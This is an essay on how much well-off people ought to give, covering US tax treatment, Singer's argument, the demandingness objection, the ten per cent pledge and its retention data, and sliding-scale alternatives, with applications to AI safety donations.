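Fewer than 14 per cent of taxpayers itemised their deductions after a 2017 tax law took effect, according to Nonprofit Law Blog's *501(c)(4) Social Welfare Organizations*. Since 2026, people who don't itemise have been able to deduct up to $1,000 of cash gifts, or $2,000 for a married couple filing together. A single person earning $100,000 who takes the standard deduction would save $220 in tax by giving $1,000, at the 22 per cent rate for that income (IRS, 2025).

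The last column below shows how much more good per dollar a 501(c)(4) would have to do to match the 501(c)(3). The figures are for a single donor who makes no other gifts, and they include only federal income tax.

| Donor | Gift to a 501(c)(3) | Tax saved | Cost to donor | Good per dollar needed from a 501(c)(4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earns $5 million, itemises | $1,000,000 | $341,250 | $658,750 | 1.52 times as much |
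| Earns $3 million, itemises | $15,000 | $0 | $15,000 | The same |
| Earns $100,000, doesn't itemise | $1,000 | $220 | $780 | 1.28 times as much |
| Earns $100,000, doesn't itemise | $10,000 | $220 | $9,780 | 1.02 times as much |

The $3 million earner saves nothing because the whole gift falls below the 0.5 per cent floor. State taxes can change these results. Gifts of shares need a separate calculation because of capital gains tax, which matters to AI company employees whose wealth is mostly in shares. But someone who earns $100,000 and gives $10,000 can almost ignore the deduction when choosing between research and advocacy.

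## How much a well-off person ought to give

A donor who has chosen a recipient still has to decide how much to give. Philosophers have argued about this for decades, mostly using examples about famine and disease, where a gift's effect is fairly easy to predict. A donor to AI safety therefore needs to know how far the philosophers' conclusions apply to gifts that will probably achieve nothing.

### Singer's argument

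By November 1971, poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had made refugees of at least nine million people from East Bengal, now Bangladesh. Keeping them alive for a year would cost about £464 million, and the rest of the world had given about £65 million. The philosopher Peter Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, argued that people in rich countries were acting wrongly by giving so little. His argument has three premises:

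1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If people can prevent something bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, they ought to do it.
3. People in rich countries can prevent such suffering and death by giving money, and much of what they would otherwise buy is far less important.

It follows that they ought to give, and to go on giving until another gift would cost them something comparably important.

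Singer illustrates the second premise with a child drowning in a shallow pond. A passer-by ought to wade in, because muddy clothes matter much less than a child's death. He points out that the premise applies however far away the victim is and however many other people could help. A passer-by who sees others standing by still ought to save the child.

He also considers the argument that nobody need give more than £5, because the refugees would have enough if everyone gave that much. The conclusion would hold if everyone did give £5, but most people won't, so a larger gift still prevents more suffering.

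Singer's argument treats as a duty some giving that most people consider charity. He thinks it is wrong to buy clothes just to look well dressed when the money could keep someone from starving. Most people, by contrast, praise those who give to famine relief but don't blame those who buy new clothes instead.

He offers two versions of the second premise. He believes the strong version, given above, is correct. The moderate version requires people to prevent something very bad only if they can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. Parents could then refuse to impoverish their family, because that would be a significant loss even if it saved someone else from a worse one.

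Singer included the moderate version to show that even a weaker principle would greatly change how rich people live. But how much it requires depends heavily on what a person counts as morally significant. In a later postscript, he accepted that someone could think fashionable clothes morally significant without being obviously irrational. He called the moderate version too weak because it made the duty too easy to avoid.

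### Why the strong version requires so much

Economists often assume that a person's welfare rises with the logarithm of their income, so that each doubling adds the same amount. If $y$ is income and $k$ is a constant, welfare and the value of one more dollar are:

$$u(y)=k\ln y, \qquad u'(y)=\frac{k}{y}$$

A dollar is therefore worth 100 times as much to someone living on $1,000 a year as to someone living on $100,000. Suppose the richer person gives $10,000, which doubles the incomes of ten people on $1,000. The donor loses $\ln(100/90)$, or about 0.105 units of welfare. The recipients gain $10\ln 2$, or about 6.9 units, which is 66 times as much.

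After that gift, the next dollar still does far more good for a poor person than for the donor:

| Share of $100,000 given away | Income left | Value of the next dollar to someone on $1,000, compared with its value to the donor |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100,000 | 100 times |
| 10% | $90,000 | 90 times |
| 50% | $50,000 | 50 times |
| 90% | $10,000 | 10 times |
| 99% | $1,000 | The same |

Under the strong version, a donor has no reason to stop before giving away 99 per cent as long as other people live on $1,000. Singer accepts this result, writing that donors would end up close to the material circumstances of a refugee.

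In practice the limit would come sooner. Ord (2014), in *Global poverty and the demands of morality*, notes that people need enough money to function and to look presentable at work, or they will lose the well-paid jobs that let them give. In *The Life You Can Save* (2022), Singer writes that no principle will be widely accepted unless it lets parents meet their own children's basic needs before those of strangers, though he doesn't extend this to luxuries. Even with these allowances, someone earning $100,000 might have to give away more than half of it.

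### The demandingness objection

Many people think a moral theory must be wrong if it requires this much. Philosophers have long made this demandingness objection against utilitarianism, the theory that people should always do whatever produces the most happiness, but it applies to other theories too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* gives the example of W. D. Ross, who believed in separate duties not to kill, lie or break promises, but thought that people must do as much good as they can without violating these duties.

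Ord distinguishes three forms of the objection. The first is that people are psychologically incapable of giving so much. He answers that some people do give away very large shares of their income, and that a donor needs only a moment of resolve to set up a standing order that is then hard to cancel. The second is that such a high demand would backfire and people would give less. Ord says this may be true, but that it concerns what to tell people rather than what they ought to do.

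The third form of the objection is that the demand is too high to be believable. Ord replies that people already accept higher demands. Suppose the police arrest you for a murder you didn't commit, and you will probably be executed unless you escape by killing the arresting officer. Most people think you must not kill the officer, even to save your own life. Slave owners were likewise morally required to free their slaves, even if doing so ruined the owners.

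These examples show that morality can require extreme sacrifices, but they are all about harming people. Someone who thinks killing a person is much worse than letting one die can accept them all and still deny that anyone must give away half their income. Ord's reply works only for people who already doubt that the difference between killing and letting die matters much.

Ord's better reply is that anyone who rejects Singer's principle and refuses to give much must accept that it is sometimes permissible to let other people die in order to buy extra luxuries. Ord finds this "supremely implausible", and it does sound bad when applied to a rich person who gives nothing. But a person who gives away half their income and then buys a cinema ticket relies on the same claim, and few people would condemn them. Ord's argument makes it hard to defend giving nothing, but it doesn't show how much a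 donor must give before they may stop.

*Responsibility and the Demands of Morality (2015)* argues instead that the cost to the giver is a "red herring" and that people really object to utilitarianism because it holds them responsible for too much. This would explain why people can resent a demand that costs them little. It also suggests that asking people to give less won't satisfy everyone who objects.

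Another way to limit responsibility is to divide it among the rich. The philosophers Liam Murphy and Kwame Anthony Appiah think the rich must end extreme poverty as a group, but each person owes only a fair share. *The Life You Can Save* cites an estimate that bringing everyone's income up to $1.90 a day would take $80 billion a year, or 0.16 per cent of the combined income of the mostly rich countries in the OECD. On that basis, someone earning $100,000 would owe $160. The real cost would be higher because the estimate leaves out the expense of getting the money to the right people. Singer's bystanders are a serious problem for this view, because it implies that a passer-by who has done a fair share of the rescuing has no duty to save a child who is still in the water.

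### What to do and what to ask of others

In 1972 Singer considered the worry that a very strict moral code might lead people to ignore morality altogether. He thought this unlikely, and added that the worry was relevant only to what people should require of others, not to what they ought to do themselves.

He later gave more weight to the question of what standard to promote publicly. *The Life You Can Save* describes Paul Farmer, a doctor at the charity Partners in Health who took no holidays but encouraged his colleagues to take them. The book suggests that lower standards may attract more people. Ord similarly thinks the best public standard might be ten per cent of income, even if people have a deeper duty to give more.

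The economist Bryan Caplan criticises this kind of thinking in *Singer and the Noble Lie*. He cites a paper by Singer and the philosopher Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek, which accepts that different moral codes may suit different groups of people and that some acts are right only if they stay secret. In an interview quoted in *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited*, Singer defends the idea by arguing that people can lose confidence in a useful rule when they learn of a justified exception. He rejects the assumption, common among colonial rulers, that one group is wiser than the people it governs.

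The charge of lying doesn't fit the advice on giving very well, since Singer and Ord have both published the higher standard alongside the lower one. But a donor who knows that campaigners chose ten per cent because it raises the most money still doesn't know how much they ought to give.

### A duty designed to be easy

In *Giving isn't demanding*, MacAskill, Mogensen and Ord (2018) propose a much lighter duty. Their "very weak principle of sacrifice" holds that "most middle-class members of affluent countries ought, morally" to devote "at least 10 percent of their income" to improving other people's lives effectively. They argue that the demandingness objection has no force at all against this principle.

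In *Effective altruism, tithing, and a principle of progressive giving*, Eamon Aloyo (2023) explains that "middle-class" here means the upper half of earners in a rich country, except people with unusually high living costs, such as those whose disability requires expensive care. Whether a duty is too demanding depends on its cost to the giver and what is at stake for everyone else. MacAskill and his colleagues measure that cost as lost well-being, not as lost freedom to pursue one's own plans.

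Estimates of how much happiness donors lose by giving come mainly from surveys of income and happiness. Americans who earn ten per cent less than others report being about 0.1 points less happy on a ten-point scale. Later research suggests a smaller loss. Giving What We Can's *Can money buy happiness?* reports that a doubling of income goes with a rise in happiness of less than two points on a 100-point scale. If happiness follows the logarithm of income, losing a tenth of income would lower happiness by less than 0.03 points out of ten. Giving What We Can asks people to pledge ten per cent of their income, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the figure comes from academic studies.

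Aloyo cites GiveWell's 2021 estimate that $4,500 given to the best health charity saves one life in expectation. By that estimate, someone earning $100,000 a year who gives a tenth would save about two lives a year. MacAskill and his colleagues calculate that charities would receive another $612 billion a year if half of Americans followed the principle. Charities couldn't keep saving lives for $4,500 each with that much money, but this isn't a problem for a single donor while most people give far less.

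The happiness figures compare different people, and losing money may feel worse than never having had it. Aloyo points to prospect theory, psychological research which finds that people feel losses more strongly than equal gains. However, earlier North American experiments had found that people enjoy spending money on others, and Aknin et al. (2013) investigated whether this is also true in poorer countries. MacAskill and his colleagues concede that one such study didn't ask anyone to give up money they had already planned to spend. Aloyo knows of no study that measures how ordinary people's happiness changes when they start giving away a tenth of their income.

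Aloyo also doubts that the duty is easy for everyone it covers. He imagines a school secretary in New York who takes home $40,000, slightly more than the median American income. At the prices he quotes, a typical one-bedroom flat and care for a baby would cost $47,400 a year, so the secretary would have to live more cheaply even before giving $333 a month. Aloyo concludes that richer people should give higher percentages. The case is a good objection to how many people the principle covers, but it hardly affects someone on $100,000 with no children.

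MacAskill and his colleagues choose a figure, ten per cent, that is well above what most people give, and then argue that giving it makes the giver only slightly less happy. They don't derive the figure from the evidence, and they admit there is nothing magical about it. The same reasoning would support other figures, because under the logarithmic relationship between income and happiness the loss grows steadily, with no threshold at ten per cent. If losing ten per cent of income lowers happiness by 0.1 points, losing 20 per cent lowers it by about 0.21 points and losing half lowers it by about 0.66.

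### Why effective altruists stop at ten per cent

The philosopher Amy Berg (2023), in *Why Ten Percent?*, finds it odd that effective altruists are strict about where to give but relaxed about how much. They call it absurd to choose a worse charity, yet accept a percentage they admit is arbitrary. She quotes an interview in which MacAskill said, "I don't think there's a privileged stopping point, philosophically", at least until people are doing almost everything they can. He called ten per cent "a totally arbitrary number" but thought it had practical advantages. It is round, achievable and much more than people would otherwise give, whereas many probably give one per cent already.

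Berg examines several possible justifications, one of which is that there is a best charity but no correct amount to give. She replies that the choice of charity is less precise than this suggests, since GiveWell alone lists four top charities. Many effective altruists are also utilitarians, who do have an exact answer about the amount, which is that they should give until another dollar would reduce their own welfare by as much as it increases the welfare of others.

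Another justification is that asking for more would put people off. The philosopher Ben Sachs doubts this, partly because of an experiment in which people who could cheat on a test to earn small payments cheated only a little. He infers that people mostly fall only slightly short of a standard, so a higher one might produce more giving. Berg thinks the experiment is weak evidence about a lifelong sacrifice. She also mentions that Giving What We Can found early on, though only from anecdotes, that more people pledged when it presented giving as an opportunity rather than an obligation.

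MacAskill defines effective altruism as a project. If it is an optional project, like pottery, people may put as much or as little into it as they like, and they have no more reason to give ten per cent than five. Effective altruists would also have no grounds for criticising other people's gifts, as Singer did when the businessman David Geffen gave millions to an arts centre.

The philosopher Theron Pummer offers a compromise. Suppose one runaway trolley is heading towards one stranger and another towards a hundred. You can stop either trolley, but not both, and you will lose an arm doing it. Pummer thinks you may refuse, but if you do give up your arm, you must save the hundred. Similarly, donors could be free to decide how much to give, but obliged to give it where it does the most good. Berg objects that this satisfies few people, because utilitarians think it is wrong to refuse to help,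 and many who reject utilitarianism don't accept that they must always choose the most effective option.

She concludes that effective altruists should raise their standard for how much to give instead of lowering their standard for which charity to choose. This follows for people who choose the best charity because they think they must do as much good as possible. Others can treat ten per cent as a useful convention, like a speed limit of 30 miles an hour, which doesn't mark the exact point where driving becomes dangerous. But a driver who sees children in the road has to slow down further, and a rich donor can't use the convention to show that they owe nothing more.

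### From poverty relief to AI safety

The argument from logarithmic welfare doesn't apply to AI safety. Under that argument, a dollar is worth 100 times as much to a person on $1,000 as to a person on $100,000, but AI safety organisations spend most of their money on skilled staff, who aren't poor. The case for these gifts depends on the chance that they prevent a catastrophe.

Singer's principle is about bad things that people have the power to prevent. In his postscript, he wrote that nobody has a duty to give aid unless it is likely to be effective. Taken literally, this would exclude nearly every gift to AI safety. Consider again a $100 million research programme with a one per cent chance of saving all eight billion people from an AI catastrophe. Suppose one donor gives $10,000 a year to a health charity for 40 years, and another gives the same amount to programmes like this one:

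| | Health charity at $4,500 per life | AI safety programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Total given | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Expected lives saved | About 89 | About 320,000 |
| Chance of saving anyone | Close to certain | One in 25,000 |

A low chance of success doesn't by itself cancel a duty to help. A passer-by should wade into the pond even if the child has only a one-in-ten chance of surviving, and a $45 gift to the health charity has only about a one-in-a-hundred chance of saving a life. But the pond case gives little guidance when the chance is one in 25,000 and billions of lives are at stake. Pummer's trolley cases don't help much either, because many people would be unsure whether to save one stranger for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion people, although the second option saves a thousand lives in expectation.

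Part of the disagreement is about whether small benefits to many people add up. Suppose $1,000 buys bednets for 200 people. At $4,500 per life saved, it lowers each person's risk of death by about one in 900. The same sum given to the AI programme lowers everyone's risk by one in ten million. Some philosophers think a duty to help must be based on a particular person's claim to that help, and each person's claim to the AI gift is very weak. Others add the claims together, which makes the AI gift look far better.

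The philosopher Hilary Greaves and MacAskill combine these considerations. They propose that a person ought to choose one of the best options when the stakes are very high, no serious moral prohibition stands in the way and the personal sacrifice is comparatively small. *In Defense of Stakes-Sensitivity* calls this principle extremely modest and argues that it is compatible with caring about individuals, including future ones. It also argues that good people want to act well and not merely do their duty, so a strong reason to give can be enough even if nobody calls giving an obligation.

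That is a fair reply to someone who would give only if forced by duty, but it doesn't establish whether the stakes are high for this particular gift. The programme above would do as much good per dollar as the health charity if its chance of success were about one in 360,000. At one per cent it would do 3,600 times as much good, and at one in ten million about one twenty-eighth as much. Donors have no reliable way to tell which of these probabilities is closest to the truth.

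An AI safety gift may also do harm. If a programme has a one per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 0.9 per cent chance of causing one that wouldn't otherwise happen, its expected benefit falls by nine-tenths, and people who think causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it would reject the programme. Such harm is plausible, given Dickens's account of how MIRI's warnings helped to inspire OpenAI. Donors may also be unable to tell whether their gift is helping, whereas someone rescuing a child from a pond can see whether the child is getting closer to the bank.

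MacAskill, Mogensen and Ord say that morality may require more when more is at stake, which makes the very weak principle more demanding. If $10,000 given to AI safety saved 8,000 lives in expectation, it would be hard to explain why a donor could stop at $10,000. A fair-share view would instead ask for very little. The $1.85 billion that the AI safety field expects in 2026 is less than 0.004 per cent of the OECD income figure in Singer's book, so a person earning $100,000 would owe about $4 towards it. Even if the field needed ten times as much, the share would be under $40.

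Writers who focus on humanity's long-term future tend to avoid the question of how much people ought to give. Berg observes that MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* hardly mentions obligation, despite its title. MacAskill asks in the book how much people today should sacrifice for future generations and writes, "I don't know the answer to this", though he thinks they should do much more than they do now.

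A donor can still settle part of the question without deciding how likely AI safety work is to succeed. Giving away ten per cent of income costs the same whoever receives it. If the chance to save two lives a year creates a duty to give $10,000, doubts about AI safety don't remove that duty, because the donor can always give to the health charity instead. A donor who reasonably believes that an AI safety organisation would do at least as much good can choose that organisation. But a duty to give much more than ten per cent because of AI would depend on a probability that nobody has been able to establish.

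## The ten per cent pledge and the case for a fixed share

Many effective altruists settle how much to give by promising a tenth of their income. Giving What We Can has invited people to make that promise publicly since 2009. According to its sign-up page, *Pledge to give*, 10,574 people have done so.

### What people promise

Someone who takes the 10% Pledge promises to give "at least 10% of what I earn" until they retire or for the rest of their life. The money must go to "whichever organisations can most effectively use it to improve the lives of others". The pledge is not legally binding, and people can resign by filling in a form.

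The ten per cent applies to lifetime income, not to each year's income, according to *5 things you've got wrong about the Giving What We Can Pledge*, a post by the organisation's staff. Members can skip a year after buying a house and catch up later. They can also combine two or three years' gifts to get a bigger tax deduction. Students and unemployed people give one per cent of their spending money until they have a regular income.

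The ten per cent pledge usually applies to income before tax, but Giving What We Can's *Is the income Pledge based on pre-tax income or post-tax income?* lets members use their income after tax for gifts that aren't tax-deductible. Someone who earns $100,000 and pays $25,000 in tax would owe $10,000 if they gave to MIRI, but $7,500 if they gave to a 501(c)(4) lobbying group.

Salary is a poor guide to how much people should give when their money is mostly in shares. *What should income mean in pledging?* (2017), by a member who worked at Google, pointed out that the pledge's definition of income at the time left out investment income and was vague about pay in stock. Members can now choose to pledge a percentage of their wealth as well, at least one per cent, and give whichever amount is larger each year. An AI company employee with a salary of $300,000 and $10 million in shares who pledged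 one per cent of their wealth would owe $100,000 a year instead of $30,000.

People can also promise more than a tenth, or choose a different pledge. Giving What We Can offers a Trial Pledge of at least one per cent of income for any period. Under the Further Pledge, donors set themselves a living allowance and give away everything above it. Companies can pledge a tenth of their profits.

### Whether gifts to AI safety count

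Gifts to AI safety organisations didn't count towards the pledge at first. In 2011 members promised to support organisations that "fight poverty in developing countries", according to *GWWC Pledge History*. Giving What We Can dropped the restriction in late 2014, after a lot of discussion.

Members may now choose any recipient they sincerely believe is the most effective at improving other people's lives. Giving What We Can's *What organisations or charities ‘count’ towards a giving pledge?* explains that the recipient doesn't have to be a charity and can be a lobbying group or one person with a promising research project. A member could therefore give to MIRI, a 501(c)(4) or an independent alignment researcher.

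The sincerity condition still excludes some gifts. Someone who gives to CFAR out of gratitude for a workshop should do so on top of the pledge, unless they also think CFAR is among the best uses of the money.

Because the pledge doesn't name a recipient, members can also move their money when an organisation changes its work as much as MIRI has.

### Large enough to matter, small enough to keep

Giving What We Can's *Why is the 10% Pledge 10%?* calls a tenth "a good balance of significant and achievable". People at most income levels in Britain and the United States give between one and five per cent, according to the organisation's *Everything you always wanted to know about the pledge* (2016). According to the same post, a British couple with one child and the median household income were in the richest 10.7 per cent of the world's population, and would still have been in the richest 11.9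 per cent after giving away a tenth.

The couple's world ranking shows how much better off they are than most people, but not whether they can pay their rent. MacAskill, Mogensen and Ord's evidence that losing a tenth of income barely affects happiness is more relevant.

A smaller request might raise more. If incomes are equal, a five per cent pledge raises more than a ten per cent pledge when more than twice as many people keep it. Among 1,000 people who each earn $100,000, a ten per cent pledge kept by 20 would raise $200,000 a year. A five per cent pledge kept by 50 would raise $250,000, even though the 20 most generous people would give half as much.

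Nobody knows how many people would take a smaller pledge, but the Trial Pledge provides a hint. *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation* (Whitfield, 2025) counts 1,259 new Trial Pledges over those two years, compared with a net gain of 1,347 full pledges, so the much smaller commitment was no more popular. This is weak evidence, because Giving What We Can promoted the full pledge more heavily from early 2024, and visitors to its website are already unusually interested in giving.

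### The precedent of the tithe

Jews and Christians have a long tradition of giving a tenth of their income to charity or to their church. Muslims give zakat, which Giving What We Can describes as between 2.5 and 20 per cent of wealth. These traditions show that whole communities, including ones much poorer than today's middle class, can come to see substantial giving as normal.

Religious traditions of giving are less useful for choosing the percentage. Zakat has lasted for centuries with different rates, so figures other than a tenth can also become a habit. Religious donors may also belong to a congregation that notices when they stop giving, whereas many people who take the 10% Pledge may never meet anyone else who has taken it.

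### An end to an open-ended duty

Anyone who accepts Singer's argument can always ask whether they should have given more. Scott Alexander suggested a way to stop asking in his 2014 essay *Nobody Is Perfect, Everything Is Commensurable*. He was writing for people who feel anxious and hate themselves for not giving enough. If they will feel that way until they give a certain amount, he wrote, they should make it ten per cent.

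Alexander admitted that the figure is a convention, which he chose because Giving What We Can and other effective altruists already used it. He called it a Schelling point, meaning an option that people settle on because each expects the others to. He thought that people would feel guilty and do nothing if they were considered bad unless they gave away everything, but that many would give ten per cent if that fully met their duty. He thought people should define a "good person" in whatever way leads to the most giving.

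He also imagined everyone in the world giving a tenth. That would raise about $7 trillion a year, while ending global poverty would cost about $100 billion a year for a couple of decades. He concluded that anyone who gives a tenth has done their part to bring about such a world.

That last argument gives only weak support for ten per cent. On Alexander's figures, poverty would end if everyone gave about 0.14 per cent of their income. He gets to ten per cent only by adding other projects, including medical research, a renaissance in the arts and several crewed missions to Mars. The argument also has the same weakness as the £5 argument that Singer rejected, because most people won't give a tenth and the problems will remain after a donor has done so.

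His argument about conventions is stronger. Once thousands of people use the same number, a newcomer has a good reason to use it too, even if eight per cent would have served as well at the start. But a convention can't reassure people who are convinced that they must give until it hurts, because a community's choice of a round number gives them no reason to feel they have given enough.

A fixed share can help people who don't know how much they owe, especially if they would otherwise give a very large share and then stop. Someone earning $100,000 a year who gives a tenth for 35 years gives $350,000 in total, compared with $100,000 if they give half for two years and then stop.

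### A number that people can copy

A pledge to give a tenth of income is easy to explain to a friend. In 2016 Giving What We Can found that new members most often heard about it through friends. About 18 per cent of its members were already giving at least a tenth, or intending to, when they joined, and many of them signed mainly to encourage others.

The value of that encouragement depends on how many people follow. Suppose each new pledge leads to an average of $r$ further pledges, each of those leads to another $r$, and so on. As long as $r$ is less than 1, the total number of pledges is:

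$$1+r+r^2+r^3+\dots=\frac{1}{1-r}$$

If one member in five inspires someone else to pledge, $r$ is 0.2 and each signature leads to 1.25 pledges in total, including the original. If one in two does, the total is two.

In the post on misconceptions, staff also claim that early signatures are particularly valuable because a list of 50,000 names would persuade many more people than a list of 50. That may be true of the list as a whole, but the first 50,000 people can't each take full credit for everyone who joins later, because the same pledges would then be counted thousands of times. For most people, the realistic benefit of signing is the chance of influencing someone they know.

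A rule that is easy to copy also has to ignore people's circumstances, which is the main objection to a flat percentage.

### A promise against backsliding

Many people intend to give once they earn more, then find other uses for the money. A pledge lets them commit before they get used to a higher income. In 2016 about 46 per cent of Giving What We Can's members had joined as students. The organisation also sends members reminders, and it cites studies in which people gave more when others, especially their peers, could see their donations. Those results support making the pledge public, but they don't show that a pledge will still affect someone's behaviour in twenty years.

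Members can resign easily, which makes the pledge less frightening to take but also less of a safeguard. Staff have compared it to marriage, which people enter intending to stay although some later leave. They consider it acceptable to leave because of serious hardship, or to take a chance to do more good that is incompatible with giving, such as putting all one's savings into founding a nonprofit. A member could therefore withdraw in good conscience to start an AI safety organisation, but not simply to have more money.

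The rule about lifetime income also seems to let donors change when they give. Someone who thinks the next five years will decide whether AI goes well could give 20 per cent now and less later. But a donor who gives less now and plans to catch up in old age loses much of the protection the pledge was meant to provide.

### How many people keep it

Giving What We Can asks members to record their donations but doesn't require it. Whitfield, who works there, found that about 59 per cent of members record a gift in their first year. The share then falls quickly and levels off at around 28 per cent. If $t$ is the number of years since someone took the pledge, this formula fits the records closely:

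$$P(t)=27.8\%+(59.4\%-27.8\%)\times 0.52^{t}$$

The records show that 44 per cent of pledgers reported a gift after one year, 36 per cent after two and 29 per cent after five. They cover only about ten years, so nobody knows whether the share will stay level for the rest of a career. The figures also count anyone who recorded a gift of any size, which may have been far less than a tenth of their income.

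Some people keep the pledge without recording their donations. To find out how many, Whitfield's team surveyed members who had recorded nothing in 2023. About ten per cent replied, and 28 of those 48 people said they had given to highly effective charities. The team then contacted 50 of the people who hadn't replied. Six said they had given nothing, and two said they had given something but didn't say how much.

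About 65 per cent of longer-standing members recorded nothing in 2023. If they gave at the same rate as the 48 who answered the first survey, around 73 per cent of all members gave that year. If those who didn't answer gave nothing, the figure is about 40 per cent. Whitfield thinks the true figure is closer to 40 per cent, because people who have kept a promise are more willing to answer questions about it. The second survey supports this, although it received only six answers.

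People who didn't give in 2023 haven't necessarily broken the pledge. Most of those who answered the second survey said they had no income or planned to give later. But not all 10,574 pledgers give away a tenth of their income every year.

The newest figures, from Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation*, show that members drop out faster than Whitfield had estimated, but that those who stay give more over time. That increase may have little to do with the pledge, because people whose careers go well can more easily afford to stay.

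### How much giving the pledge causes

Members who record donations give an average of $8,491 a year. Whitfield assumes that people join at about 30 and retire at about 65. If every member gave that amount for 35 years, each pledge would produce about $297,000. Because so many stop recording gifts, the average comes to only about ten years' worth, or $88,199. Whitfield then makes four adjustments:

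| Adjustment | Amount per new pledge |
|---|---|
| Recorded gifts until retirement | $88,199 |
| Add 14% for gifts that members don't record | $100,600 |
| Discount later gifts by 3.5% a year | $60,960 |
| Keep the 77% that goes to highly effective charities | $47,192 |
| Keep the 33% that people wouldn't have given without Giving What We Can | $15,446 |

The 77 per cent covers charities that Giving What We Can or a similar evaluator recommends or supports, and a few that promote effective giving. A gift to a small AI safety group without such an endorsement could fulfil the pledge and still not count towards this figure.

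The 33 per cent figure is the least certain. It comes from surveys that asked members how much they would have given if they had never come across Giving What We Can. Those who gave around $10,000 a year attributed about two-thirds of their giving to the organisation, while a group that gave an average of $120,000 attributed 41 per cent. Whitfield assumed that the organisation had influenced non-respondents half as much as respondents, and admits there was no strong reason for choosing half. People also find it hard to judge what they would otherwise have given, and may overstate the influence of an organisation they like.

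More pessimistic assumptions reduce the final figure from $15,446 to $5,824. The figure in the previous evaluation was about $24,000, mainly because that evaluation assumed that average giving didn't fall over time. The figure in the 2025 evaluation is again about $15,000, after major changes to the method.

Even if $15,000 is right, it doesn't isolate the effect of making a promise, because someone who had never encountered Giving What We Can would have missed its recommendations, website and community too. The figure also can't show whether a promise of five or fifteen per cent would have worked better.

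Self-selection makes it easy to overrate the pledge. Suppose 18 of every 100 members would have given a tenth anyway, as in 2016, and they all keep giving. If 40 of the 100 give in a typical year, the pledge hardly changed the giving of almost half the active donors. Comparing members with the general public, who give one to five per cent, would credit the pledge with all of the members' extra giving. Whitfield's surveys are meant to avoid this mistake, but they depend on members knowing their own motives.

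An experiment would be more convincing. Giving What We Can could randomly show visitors either a five or a ten per cent pledge and, five years later, compare how much each group had given, including the people who didn't sign. Comparing only those who signed would reintroduce self-selection.

The same caution applies to the Trial Pledge. About one in ten trials leads to a full pledge, and according to the 2025 evaluation, people who upgrade are much more likely to keep giving than the average member. They may have formed a habit during the trial, or it may just have discouraged those who would have given up later. Either result is useful to an individual donor, because giving ten per cent for a year is a fairly cheap way to find out whether doing so for life is realistic.

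## The case against a flat share, and the alternatives

A single giving rule for thousands of people will suit some of them badly. Alyssa Vance raised several objections in *Contra the Giving What We Can pledge* (2016), and commenters, including some who had taken the pledge, answered many of them. Vance guessed that many effective altruists, who were highly skilled but not yet well paid, should give less than one per cent of their income, while a typical billionaire should perhaps give 90 per cent or more.

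### When ten per cent costs everyone the same

Vance first wrote that a flat share was more painful for people on low incomes because welfare rises with the logarithm of income. A reader pointed out that the mathematics doesn't support this. If welfare is $k\ln y$, someone who gives away a share $s$ of their income loses:

$$k\ln y-k\ln\big((1-s)y\big)=-k\ln(1-s)$$

The loss doesn't depend on $y$, so the loss from giving ten per cent is $0.105k$ whether the donor earns \$30,000 or \$1 million. Vance changed the text to say that poorer donors suffer more for each unit of good they do.

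A different assumption about welfare gives a different answer. Suppose welfare is $-1/y$, so that extra income loses its value faster than it does under the logarithm. The donor's loss is then:

$$\frac{1}{(1-s)y}-\frac{1}{y}=\frac{s}{(1-s)y}$$

Someone on \$100,000 who gives ten per cent loses 1/900,000. For everyone to lose that amount, each person's share must be:

$$s=\frac{y}{y+900{,}000}$$

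The table below compares this with welfare that follows the logarithm of income, and with welfare that follows the square root, where extra income loses its value more slowly.

| Income | Share if welfare is the square root of income | Share if welfare is the logarithm of income | Share if welfare is −1/income |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 18% | 10% | 3% |
| $100,000 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| $300,000 | 6% | 10% | 25% |
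| $1,000,000 | 3% | 10% | 53% |

*Pledge schedules under equal sacrifice of utility* derives how the share people give should change with income. If utility is logarithmic in income, doubling someone's income halves the value of their next dollar, and equal sacrifice requires everyone to give the same share. If doubling income cuts that value by more than half, richer people should give a larger share, and if by less than half, a smaller one. Surveys of income and happiness fit the logarithm fairly well, which favours a flat share. Other estimates vary, partly because many measure attitudes to risk, which may not show how much a dollar matters to someone richer.

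Equal sacrifice may also be the wrong goal. If welfare rises with the logarithm of income, someone who gives ten per cent of a $1 million income loses as much welfare as someone who gives ten per cent of $30,000, but the charity gets 33 times as much. Thomas Kwa, in *A sliding scale for donation percentage*, argues that people should give up more welfare when each unit they give up benefits others more. On that view, richer people should give a larger share even if the logarithmic assumption is correct.

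### Wealth, children and debts

Two people who each earn $100,000 owe the same under a flat share of income, even if one has $1 million in savings and the other has two children and a student loan. Someone who owned $100 billion of property but had no income would owe nothing. In *Effective altruism, tithing, and a principle of progressive giving*, Aloyo points out that the average white American has about six times as much wealth as the average Black American, mainly because of past and present racism. Two people on the same salary may therefore face very different risks if they lose their jobs.

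Giving What We Can partly deals with this by letting people pledge a share of their wealth, and its page *How do I decide which pledge to take?* suggests a rate of 2.5 per cent. A wealth pledge increases what the rich owe but doesn't reduce what an indebted parent owes. Such a parent could instead take a Trial Pledge at a lower rate.

Exemptions for people with high costs have a drawback too. Aloyo cites psychological research showing that richer people tend to think giving is harder for them than poorer people think it is. If a rule excuses anyone whose costs are unusually high, many fairly rich people will decide that it excuses them. Aloyo uses this against the vague exemption in MacAskill, Mogensen and Ord's principle, but it is also a problem for his own proposal, which lets donors count even more kinds of cost.

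### Whether ten per cent sets too low a target for the rich

Vance also worried that a standard of ten per cent would lead rich donors to give too little. This could matter a lot because a few people supply most of the money. According to Kwa, GiveWell's 20 largest donors in 2023 gave more than its other 31,890 donors combined. If those 20 were giving ten per cent of their income and raised that share to 65 per cent, GiveWell would receive almost four times as much in total.

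Defenders of the pledge reply that it is to give "at least" 10 per cent. One of Vance's readers had pledged 20 per cent. Singer has taken the 10% Pledge but says he gives much more, according to *The Life You Can Save vs 10% Pledge*. Jeff Kaufman, who has long blogged about giving, reports that he and his wife have been giving half their income, and that another donor, Allan Saldanha, has given 75 per cent since 2019.

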